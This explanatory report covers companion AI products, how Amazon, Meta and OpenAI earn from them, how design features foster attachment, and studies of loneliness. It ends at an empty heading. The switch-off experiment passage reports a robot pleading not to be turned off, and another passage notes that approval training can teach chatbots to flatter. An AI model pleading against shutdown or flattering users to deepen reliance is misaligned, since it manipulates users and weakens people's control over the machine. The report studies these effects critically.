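# Companion Products Made by Retail, Advertising and Data Companies: Attachment, Data Collection and Selling

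## What companion products are and how their makers earn money

A companion product is a device or app designed for an ongoing social relationship with its user. It talks with the user in a consistent personality and usually remembers some of what they said before. The term covers companion apps, social robots, AI toys, and smart speakers with a personality. In most current products, the replies come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several companies in this market earn most of their money elsewhere, from shops, advertising or data, and may want something different from a conversation than the user does.

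A companion app is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, partner or confidant. A well-known example is Replika, whose users name a character and chat with it over months or years. A social robot mainly interacts with people and does few or no chores. Sprout, a humanoid robot from the New York firm Fauna Robotics, is three and a half feet tall and can dance the Twist and pick up a teddy bear, but it cannot lift anything heavy. AI toys, such as Curio's plush toy Gabbo, hold conversations with children. Smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, house a voice assistant, which in the Echo is Alexa.

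Curio and Replika's maker have sold companionship from the start, but Amazon launched the Echo in November 2014 as a speaker that played music, set alarms, answered questions and added things to a shopping list. Mark Stephen Meadows, who ran a firm that built conversational characters, reviewed the launch in Robohub's *Amazon's Echo* (2014). He granted that voice assistants could become "likable, little AI companions" but doubted that this was Amazon's plan, and called the Echo a point of sale. A decade later, in February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that runs on language models and has a fuller personality. Some people who bought an Echo as a speaker may therefore now own a companion they didn't set out to buy.

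General assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI are borderline companion products, as are newer personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. Their makers market them as help with work and errands, but people also confide in them. Meta and OpenAI have been fairly open about how they expect to make money from these products.

### Five sources of income

The most obvious source of income is the sale of the device. Fauna charges $50,000 for a Sprout. Makers also have good reason to look for recurring income, because a buyer pays for the device once, but the servers that produce its conversation cost money for as long as the owner keeps talking to it.

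Users pay for subscriptions at regular intervals. In January 2026, OpenAI's consumer plans cost $8, $20 and $200 a month, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. Advertising also brings in recurring revenue, but the money comes from businesses that want users' attention. Businesses also pay retail commissions, but only when a user buys something.

Data used elsewhere in the business is the hardest source of income to see. A company can use the interaction data from a conversation (audio, transcript, time, requests made and actions taken) to choose advertisements on a different service or to train its next model. These uses involve no payment, so outsiders can only guess at the data's value.

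### Amazon

Amazon can earn in all five ways. It sells the speakers, includes Alexa+ in Prime membership (non-members pay $19.99 a month under the terms announced in 2025), runs the shop, sells advertising in it and holds the purchase records. Its advertising brought in $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). In the twelve months to the end of September, it brought in $78.0 billion, compared with $2.95 billion in 2016, according to Rijo's *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (2026).

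Advertising brings in a small share of Amazon's total quarterly sales of $201.9 billion, but that revenue is large relative to the company's profit. Amazon (2026) reported combined operating income of $10.3 billion on sales of $156 billion for its North American and international segments, which include the shops and the advertising. If Amazon keeps at least 55 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, the rest of the two segments ran at a loss. A device that brings people to the shop is thus worth more to Amazon than the margin on what they buy, because advertisers pay to reach them there. The results give no separate figure for Alexa, so how much a talking speaker contributes can only be inferred.

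In March 2026 Amazon also bought Fauna Robotics for an undisclosed price, just under two months after Fauna introduced Sprout as a friendly robot for settings such as homes and schools. According to Associated Press' *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026), the first customers were research laboratories and companies, including Disney, which use the robot as a platform for their own software. Amazon said that Fauna's founders and staff would look for "new ways to make our customers' lives better and easier." In 2024 Amazon had dropped its purchase of the vacuum maker iRobot, an earlier attempt to enter household robotics, after trouble with regulators in Europe and the United States. The Fauna deal gives Amazon a team that knows how to make a robot likeable, but not yet a household companion through which it can sell goods. Sprout is a development machine,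 and its $50,000 price is little guide to what Amazon would charge for a household companion or how it would earn from one.

Chinese retailers also make companion products. Since 2017, Alibaba has sold the Tmall Genie, a speaker that lets people order from its Tmall shop by voice. JD.com released a speaker with the speech company iFlytek in 2015, and in 2025 it launched JoyInside, a conversational system that toy and robot makers can build into their products.

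### Meta

Meta took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from advertising (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This makes it natural for Meta to use conversations to learn what people might buy. It has done so openly since December 16, 2025, having announced that it would use people's voice and text exchanges with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see (Meta, 2025). Meta gave the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI when it announced this.

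Meta says it does not choose ads based on what people tell its AI about their health, politics, religion or philosophy, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation, or trade union membership. It combines data only across accounts that the user has linked, so chats on an unlinked WhatsApp account do not affect what appears on Instagram. The policy change initially applied in most regions. Meta still collects a broad range of data. Open Terms Archive tracks changes in companies' terms, and its *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* lists the user's prompts, the AI's replies, the actions requested, the feedback given, and what other people have told Meta's AI about the user.

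Roytburg (2025) quoted an expert who predicted, based on Meta's incentive, that the company would next design bots to keep people talking. The policy itself concerns what Meta does with conversations, and Meta could apply it without making them longer.

Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. It reads email, books travel, fills in forms and makes purchases, asking for approval before it pays. It also remembers details a person mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, talking to it "works just like messaging another person", and Meta does not pass the conversations to its ad systems. Muse carries no advertising. Most use is free, and subscriptions are $20 and $100 a month. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

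A user who mentions hiking to Meta AI may later see an advertisement for boots. Meta promises not to use remarks made to Muse this way. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, pointed out that this promise is a policy, not a technical limit, at least until Meta ships a planned version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

On Meta's October earnings call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would charge fees on transactions that Muse helps people make, and that he expected businesses to pay them. Meta usually builds a huge audience for a product before trying to make money from it, but Zuckerberg said it would move "somewhat sooner" this time. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, reported two reasons for this, the computing bill and the amount of shopping people already do through Muse. Meta has not published the size of the fee.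 Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, found that only goods in Meta's own catalogue get a checkout inside the chat, which may be a sign of where the fee would apply.

Muse may still help Meta's advertising business. Online shops commonly report visits and purchases to Meta, which uses the reports to target advertisements. The analyst Abdullah Al Rezwan has argued that when Muse visits shops for its user, those visits can still inform what Facebook and Instagram show, so Muse may never need ads of its own. Rijo (2026) summarised the argument in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*, noting that it is one analyst's view and that Meta's rules have not changed. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store, complaining that the agent captured shoppers' credentials without identifying itself. Amazon also has a commercial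 reason to want shoppers to visit the store themselves, because it has $78 billion of advertising to protect.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a subscription business with a very large free audience. 송 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* that in December 2026 it had more than 100 million paying users, including those on business plans, and more than 1.2 billion weekly users, which means roughly one user in twelve pays.

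OpenAI also earns money by showing advertisements in ChatGPT. It began on February 9, 2026, with adults in the United States on the free plan and the $8 plan, and by August had extended the ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and how the user has reacted to earlier ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI labels the ads, places them apart from the answer, and keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

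OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is an unusual commitment for a company that sells advertising, and it addresses the right worry. But outsiders have no obvious way to check it, and longer use still creates more places to put advertisements. In September the company began testing a format in which the user clicks an advertisement and then talks to the advertiser's own agent (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

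Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, follow the older model of charging users a subscription. They appear as small fuzzy characters, learn the user's preferences and look for ways to help before anyone asks. Fortune reported in December 2026 that they can also buy things through accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them in September for paying customers only and opened them to the $20 plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago and prepares a refund request. The subscriber pays for this service, and the shop loses money. A company that earned its money from shops' fees could build the same feature but would have less reason to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,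 as expecting a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", but it is unclear who will pay for that product.

### Where the user's interest and the company's part

Leaving out the device price, which comes once, a simple sum describes what a company earns from one user in a month:

Monthly income = subscription + (ad income per hour × hours of use) + (commission rate × purchases routed to paying sellers) + value of the data elsewhere

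The user, however, gains a good deal from the first hours of company or help in a month and less from later ones, which at some point begin to displace sleep, work or friends. That the benefit rises and then falls is an assumption, and the turning point surely differs from person to person.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the user's benefit in dollars is 4h − 0.1h², where h is the hours of use in a month. The benefit peaks at 20 hours. A free product earns 45 cents per hour of use: 20 cents from advertising, 20 cents from a 5% commission on the $4 of goods its user buys through it each hour, and data worth 5 cents. A rival product charges a flat $10 a month and earns nothing else.

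| Hours a month | User's benefit | Income, free product | Income, subscription product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $30 | $4.50 | $10 |
| 20 | $40 | $9.00 | $10 |
| 30 | $30 | $13.50 | $10 |
| 40 | $0 | $18.00 | $10 |

Up to 20 hours, the user and the maker of the free product both gain from more use. Between 20 and 40 hours, the company's income doubles while the user's benefit falls to zero. The user also loses much more than the company gains. At 30 hours, one more hour loses the user about $2 of benefit and earns the company 45 cents. The company can add those hours by making the product better or by using dark patterns, which are designs that change choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense.

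The commission creates a second conflict of interest, even if the user spends no extra time with the product. Suppose the user asks for a kettle. One seller offers it for $50 and pays the 5% commission, and another offers the same kettle for $45 and pays no commission. If the product recommends the $50 kettle and the user buys it, the company earns $2.50 and the user pays $5 more than necessary.

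One reply is that subscription companies also gain from overuse, more than the table suggests. They depend on renewals, and attachment (an emotional bond that shows in seeking the product out, missing it or grieving its loss) keeps people renewing. Suppose that, out of habit or attachment, 90% of 20-hour users and 95% of 40-hour users stay on from each month to the next. The lighter users then stay 10 months on average and the heavier users 20, so the subscription company collects $100 from each lighter user and $200 from each heavier one. At the same renewal rates, the free product earns $90 from each lighter user and $360 from each heavier one.

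Computing costs reduce the subscription company's motive to prolong use. At 15 cents an hour, it clears $70 on the lighter user and $80 on the heavier one, so it has little reason to get users hooked. Above about 17 cents, it would prefer the lighter user. The free product still makes $60 on the lighter user and $240 on the heavier one. A flat fee therefore weakens the motive to prolong use, but much of the protection comes from the cost of computing and will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

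Another reply is that reputation restrains retailers, because one that recommends bad kettles gets returns and loses customers who are worth far more than one commission. Companies also need to win consumers' trust before agents can earn them much. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, and 송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments in 2026 below 1%. Reputation does restrain companies, but it depends on customers noticing a problem. Robohub's 2014 article recounts how children ran up charges inside apps on their parents' Amazon accounts. Amazon employees described the problem in December 2011 as a "near house on fire". The company began to require a password for charges above $20 in March 2012, but it did not change its system to obtain the account holder's informed consent until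 June 2014, after thousands of complaints and the involvement of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Parents could see those charges on their bills, whereas no bill shows customers that a recommendation was slightly worse than it could have been.

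## How design makes people attached to a machine

People treat machines socially in response to very slight cues, and they did so decades before any machine could hold a real conversation. Companies that profit from attachment can build on this tendency.

### The social response to computers

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on thirty-five studies in which a computer or a screen took the place of a real person or thing. They concluded that everyone automatically responds socially to media, even when they think it unreasonable. People can respond this way without believing that the machine is human. Because participants did not notice that they were behaving socially, Reeves and Nass relied more on what they did than on what they said.

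People tend to rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when someone else does. In their best-known experiment, Nass et al. tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the average scores as 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) The program had no face and used the phrase "this computer", never "I". Nass et al. saw the same pattern in another 30 people when the computer had a voice.

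Heyselaar repeated the text version in 2022 with 132 people, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that social behaviour from a desktop computer was new in the early 1990s and no longer is. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share data, and so were polite in both rooms. The scores fit this second explanation slightly better, since both are close to the polite score from the 1990s, but a comparison across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence.

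The claim that everyone responds socially to every machine looks too strong after this. The replication is weaker evidence about companion products, which have the voices, names and personalities that the experimenters kept out of their desktop program. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should hold for language models because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues. But if novelty matters, people should eventually respond less socially to chatbots too. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people behaved more socially toward an interviewer when told it was human than when told it was a computer.

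ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, drew people in after very little conversation. Its best-known script imitated a therapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. When a user typed that her boyfriend "made me come here," the program repeated her words with the pronouns switched. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room.

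Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history, found signs that someone had tidied up its most famous conversation before publication, and their team wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites. They still conclude that the secretary used the program, and they now believe they know her name. Her request suggests that she had come to regard the exchange as private, even from the program's creator, though it doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her. Other users were more thoroughly deceived, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

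### Amazon's Astro

Amazon introduced Astro, its first household robot, in 2021. It has wheels, cameras, microphones and a screen that shows a pair of eyes. Hae Won Park, a robotics researcher on sabbatical from MIT, joined Amazon's hardware lab to work on how people interact with it. According to Amazon's profile of Park, customer feedback had shown Park that "people really want to build relationships with the robot", and Park thought this required a rich character that was easy to understand. Park also thought household robots should "become sort of like pets".

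### Voice and name

A voice and a name suggest that one lasting individual is inside the machine. Saying "Alexa" before a request takes the same form as calling a person by name.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tested whether a name and a life story together make people hesitate to hit a robot. They showed 101 people a small insect-like toy robot, handed them a mallet and told them to hit it. People who had read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and liked the colour red hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for people who had read nothing. But a different story, which called the toy "this object" instead of naming it, produced a hesitation of 6.1 seconds, so the story seems to matter more than the name. Both effects only just reached statistical significance.

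People who scored high on a test of concern for others hesitated longer than low scorers, which suggests that they felt something for the toy and were not just reluctant to break it. The early politeness studies suggest that text was enough to make people polite, though a voice may still strengthen the impression of a person.

### Face and gaze

Eyes that turn toward a speaker make a machine seem attentive, and large eyes in a large head make it look like a baby. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that babyish features make adults want to protect the young, and Amazon's profile cites this idea to explain the appeal of robots.

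Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, asked 156 people to rate the cuteness of 251 robots and the feelings each evoked. They asked another 152 people how much they wanted to take care of the robots. The cuter the first group found a robot, the more the second group wanted to look after it. Using separate groups is a strength because a person who likes a robot might otherwise rate it highly on everything. Cuter robots also seemed younger and were more likely to have facial features, as Lorenz's idea would predict. These are correlations from online surveys, and they don't isolate the effect of a robot's gaze following someone across a room.

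A humanlike body also seems to matter. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), people who saw someone mistreat a two-legged or humanoid robot reacted with anger and sorrow, and one "felt bad for the poor little dude". People who saw a spider-shaped robot mostly did not use such language.

A machine's face may affect people's first impression more than their lasting attachment. Perugia and colleagues cite research in which cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot but did not lead to acceptance, which depended on usefulness. Park also thinks big eyes are not enough to create a lasting bond.

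### Movement and touch

Darling and colleagues did not find that movement made people more reluctant to hit a toy, though roboticists often assume that people are drawn to machines whose movement makes them look alive. People hesitated for 4.8 seconds before hitting a toy they had seen moving and 5.1 seconds before hitting one they had seen only at rest. Reading a story about the toy raised the average hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds when the toy was motionless, but when it moved, the difference was too small to be reliable. Darling and colleagues suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its adventures, or that some participants disliked insects.

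Astro's designers want it to move in response to what the user does. The profile's examples are a nod, a grin or a raised eyebrow, which make the user feel that the machine is gradually learning about them. The mallet experiment did not test this idea, because the toy's scuttling had nothing to do with the person watching.

A robot that purrs when someone strokes it can also seem to enjoy the contact. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes an experiment in which 40 volunteers watched videos of a robot that purred and babbled in response to affection and cried and choked in response to abuse. Watching the abuse made them physically agitated. In a second experiment, brain scans of 14 people showed similar responses to affection toward the robot and affection toward a human. However, the volunteers watched the robot without handling it themselves.

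### Memory and self-disclosure

Users feel that a companion knows them when it brings up last week's job interview. If it talks about its own preferences or worries, it seems to trust them, and they may want to confide in return.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, while a hidden experimenter chose its lines. With some participants, the robot kept strictly to the task. With others, it joked, used warm phrasing, said it liked sunshine, mentioned its coming birthday and referred back to earlier parts of the conversation. At the end, the experimenter told everyone that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

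People liked the friendly version more, and liking the robot more was associated with more stress after the decision. But they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. The researchers varied memory and self-disclosure together, so the results don't show which one made the robot likeable. The robot also had very little to remember after ten minutes, whereas a companion app can draw on months of conversation.

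### Apparent need for care

A plea from the robot had a much larger effect on the same participants' behavior. For about half of them, the robot responded to the offer by saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Among those who switched it off, people who heard the plea took an average of 10.0 seconds to try, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who didn't. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it, while others were curious about what would happen next or afraid of doing something wrong.

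People who heard the plea from the businesslike robot hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average. With the chatty robot, the average was 6.2 seconds. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the result may mean that part of the delay was surprise.

IEEE Spectrum describes an earlier version of this experiment from 2007, in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology used a talking, cat-like robot called the iCat. People hesitated about three times as long before switching it off when it had been intelligent and agreeable as when it had been neither. Everyone eventually switched the robot off when an experimenter insisted, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*.

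People can feel sorry for a robot even if it doesn't use words. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University, let people choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. Wieringa warned that companies could use such emotional displays to increase profits, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*.

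An anecdote in the blog Every Goddamn Day (2016) describes behavior closer to attachment than a few seconds of hesitation in a laboratory. The company Catalia Health placed robotic weight-loss coaches in patients' homes and came back for them after two months. The patients had named the robots, dressed them in hats and scarves, and did not want to let them go.

### Speaking first

Many assistants wait for a command, but a product that starts the conversation or comes over uninvited seems to have noticed something and to want company. Muse and Dots already make unprompted suggestions, and the designers of a robot called the Familiar have made this behaviour one of its main features.

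The Familiar is a furry, freckled robot. Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, unveiled a prototype in May 2026, and sales should begin in 2027. Banino (2026) reports in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet substitute* that the robot learns its owners' routines and moods, may nuzzle someone who is stressed, and approaches someone who has been staring at a phone for too long. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, said it notices such things "the way another person would".

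Like Astro, the Familiar relies on a pet-like body and the impression that it is getting to know its owner, but it has no screen and its maker doesn't run a store. Renfrew said that the company has "no business model that profits from your time and engagement" and wants owners to become more connected to their lives, "not more attached to the machine". This aim is in tension with Angle's description of machines that "build and sustain human connection". The company expects the price to resemble the cost of owning a pet. If that means monthly payments, the company will have the same interest in renewals as any subscription business.

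Reeves and Nass found that motion toward a viewer, even on a screen, draws attention and increases physiological arousal, so people will probably notice an approaching robot. The makers hypothesize that an uninvited nuzzle also builds a bond, but this has not yet been established.

### Deliberate choices and training on approval

Robot makers choose most of these features deliberately. The roboticist Brian Scassellati, quoted in Every Goddamn Day, makes educational robots cute so that children don't stop to wonder whether they want to play with them, and calls this "a very deliberate design choice". Perugia and colleagues note that Breazeal, who worked on the mallet experiment, has acknowledged how much the field borrows from the way infants and caregivers interact.

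It is harder to tell with chatbots. The maker chooses the name and voice, and decides whether the product stores memories or sends the first message. But the manner of its replies comes partly from training. A language model first learns from human writing, which is full of people saying "I", confiding and sympathising. Developers then commonly train it on human approval, by having people compare replies and making the kind they prefer more likely. If raters see many pairs of equally accurate replies and pick the warmer one 55 times in 100, the model will tend to become warmer, even if nobody asked for warmth. It can learn to flatter in the same way.

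*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) describes how a chatbot that mirrors a user's language seems responsive, which creates closeness and trust even though no mental state lies behind the mirroring. A company may not have planned this effect, but once it has seen the effect in its product, it chooses whether to keep it.

Makers could, for example, change a machine's use of the first person. MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'* summarises an interview with Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has seen humanlike chatbots become "dangerously enmeshed" with people. Collins (2026), in *'This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go'*, reports an MIT professor's call for AI toys to stop telling children "I love you". Removing "I" might achieve less than its supporters hope, because students in the original politeness experiment were polite to a computer that never used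 the word.

### Cuteness as a dark pattern

In 2019, the researchers Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots is itself a dark pattern. They had given much of the reasoning in The Conversation two years earlier. A cute robot looks weak and in need of protection, so its owner feels in charge. Designers strengthen this impression by leaving out limbs, speech or mobility. But the robot also has cameras, microphones and an internet connection. People who feel warmly toward a device are less uneasy about the data it collects, a point Lacey and Caudwell take from the media scholar Luke Stark. Perugia and colleagues add that a robot's big eyes often hide its cameras, and that charmed buyers may not think about the terms of service.

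Amazon's profile presents Astro as something like a pet, and Park also calls it "a sensor-rich system". This combination has raised privacy concerns. Park responds that Amazon puts great effort into ethical practices and into being open about how it uses the information Astro collects.

The evidence that cuteness makes people less wary is mixed. Perugia and colleagues cite two experiments in which babyish features made robots seem more trustworthy and one in which they made no difference. People who trust a robot's face may also still object to its camera. A direct test would give people either a cute robot or a plain one with the same sensors, and count how many in each group switch the camera off.

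Lacey and Caudwell are less convincing about the missing limbs. They wrote that engineers could easily have made a home robot that did everything, but this was not true in 2017, and Sprout is still far from being such a robot. Leaving out arms saves a great deal of money, whether or not it makes the robot more charming.

Cuteness is a dark pattern if it leads people to accept data collection that they would otherwise refuse, whatever the designers intended. An equally cute robot that did not share its recordings would be hard to describe that way. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that the basic problem with any technology in the home, cute or not, is that "someone else designed and controls it". Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises his opinion piece.

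### One-way bonds

Scheutz argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* that a robot does not have to be cute for its owner's attachment to be exploited. Human emotions evolved among creatures that had them too, and some empathy or guilt normally holds back a person who wants to exploit a friend. A robot can cause the same attachment without having anything that holds it back. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its relationship with the owner to sell products.

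A retailer that makes the robot would not need to hack it. Concern for its reputation may restrain the company, but that restraint comes from outside the user's relationship with the robot.

Scheutz's remedy is to build robots that process emotion and could have feelings about themselves and others. This would help only if the feelings could overrule the company's instructions, and a company that can adjust its robot's guilt can make it too weak to do so. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz later co-wrote, is more moderate. It recommends rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the risks of deception and unnoticed influence.

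People become attached to all sorts of things. They name their cars, and Banino points out that owners of robot vacuum cleaners name them, decorate them and even mourn them when they break. Attachment is therefore no proof that a company has manipulated anyone. But a conversational product gives a company far more ways to use that attachment than an ordinary vacuum cleaner does. It can mention a brand of coffee, sound hurt when its owner wants to cancel a subscription, and adapt its approach to the person.

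Another reply is that expressive design makes machines easier to use. Reeves and Nass argued that people are already experts in social relationships, so a machine that follows social rules needs no manual. Park similarly wants robots to be "readable". This helps people, especially those who struggle with menus and settings, but only some expressive features make a machine easier to use. A nod that confirms a command gives the user accurate information about the machine. When a robot with no fears says it is scared and pleads to stay on, the user learns nothing about how to operate it and gets a false reason to leave it running.

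## What emotional reliance does to people

Attachment to a companion product can be harmless, and it may do some people good. The larger worry is emotional reliance, which means turning to the product for comfort or company so much that it affects mood, habits or human relationships. Researchers have studied it mainly by measuring loneliness, wellbeing and time spent with other people. Talking to a chatbot can make people feel better for a while, but trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found no lasting benefit and little harm. The more worrying results concern heavy users and are the hardest to interpret.

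### Which way the correlation runs

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a companion app, so its users can be lonelier than other people even if it helps them. In an invented example, 100 lonely people each score 60 on a loneliness scale and 100 others each score 30. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion app, which lowers each user's score by 5 points. The users now average 50 and the non-users about 41. A survey would show that users were about nine points lonelier than non-users, even though the app had made each user less lonely.

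Following the same people over time can suggest whether chatbot use or loneliness increased first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Each may increase the other, but a divorce or a move to a new city could also cause both.

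Random assignment deals with this problem. If chance decides who gets a chatbot, the two groups should be about equally lonely at the start and about equally likely to go through a divorce.

### Two weeks without AI

In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

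Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. This group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Most of these people did not rely on ChatGPT emotionally. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead. An assistant can apparently displace human contact without anyone becoming attached to it, by answering questions people used to ask each other.

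There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people remaining in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for dropout and got similar results, but such an adjustment can only use what the researchers know about the people who left.

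Two weeks after the trial ended, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, although ChatGPT's usage records no longer showed a significant difference between them. People may have kept social habits they formed during the break from AI, or the 442 who answered the later survey may have been unusual. The benefit of stopping was no greater for people who used AI for more minutes a day, but it was greater for those who had held an account for longer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the harm comes from the number of hours spent using AI.

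### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They built the chatbot on an early OpenAI language model and instructed it to be creative and very talkative. Talking to it relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube. In a separate experiment, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

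The researchers recruited 601 people for the 15-minute experiment and excluded 305 of them for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when they included those people. The main analysis compared only 54 people who talked to the chatbot with 46 who talked to a person. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

Users of companion apps often credit them with relieving loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews in Apple's app store mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Of those Replika reviews, 89% were positive. People who felt worse may have left without writing a review, so these figures are better evidence of why people use Replika than of how well it works.

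Feeling better after a conversation may not make someone less lonely in general. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another new student they did not know, or writing a brief journal entry. Only those who texted a person reported less loneliness at the end, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than journaling did.

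Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need a chance to give support as well as receive it, which a chatbot can't offer. The trial didn't test this explanation directly. It also tested only fairly light use, with students exchanging about eight to ten messages on average, according to Gizmodo.

Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, pointed out that students have many opportunities to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person. This is the best argument for companion products. Texting with a stranger every day is better than texting with a chatbot, but many lonely people don't have a stranger who will text them every day.

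### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with social life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Fewer than 80 people in each group finished, so the trial could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

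People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score better on a separate scale of social health. They may have overestimated the app's benefit, or the scale may not have captured it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial. This is good evidence against the claim that most people who try a companion app get hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because the participants were paid and randomly assigned an app.

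### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

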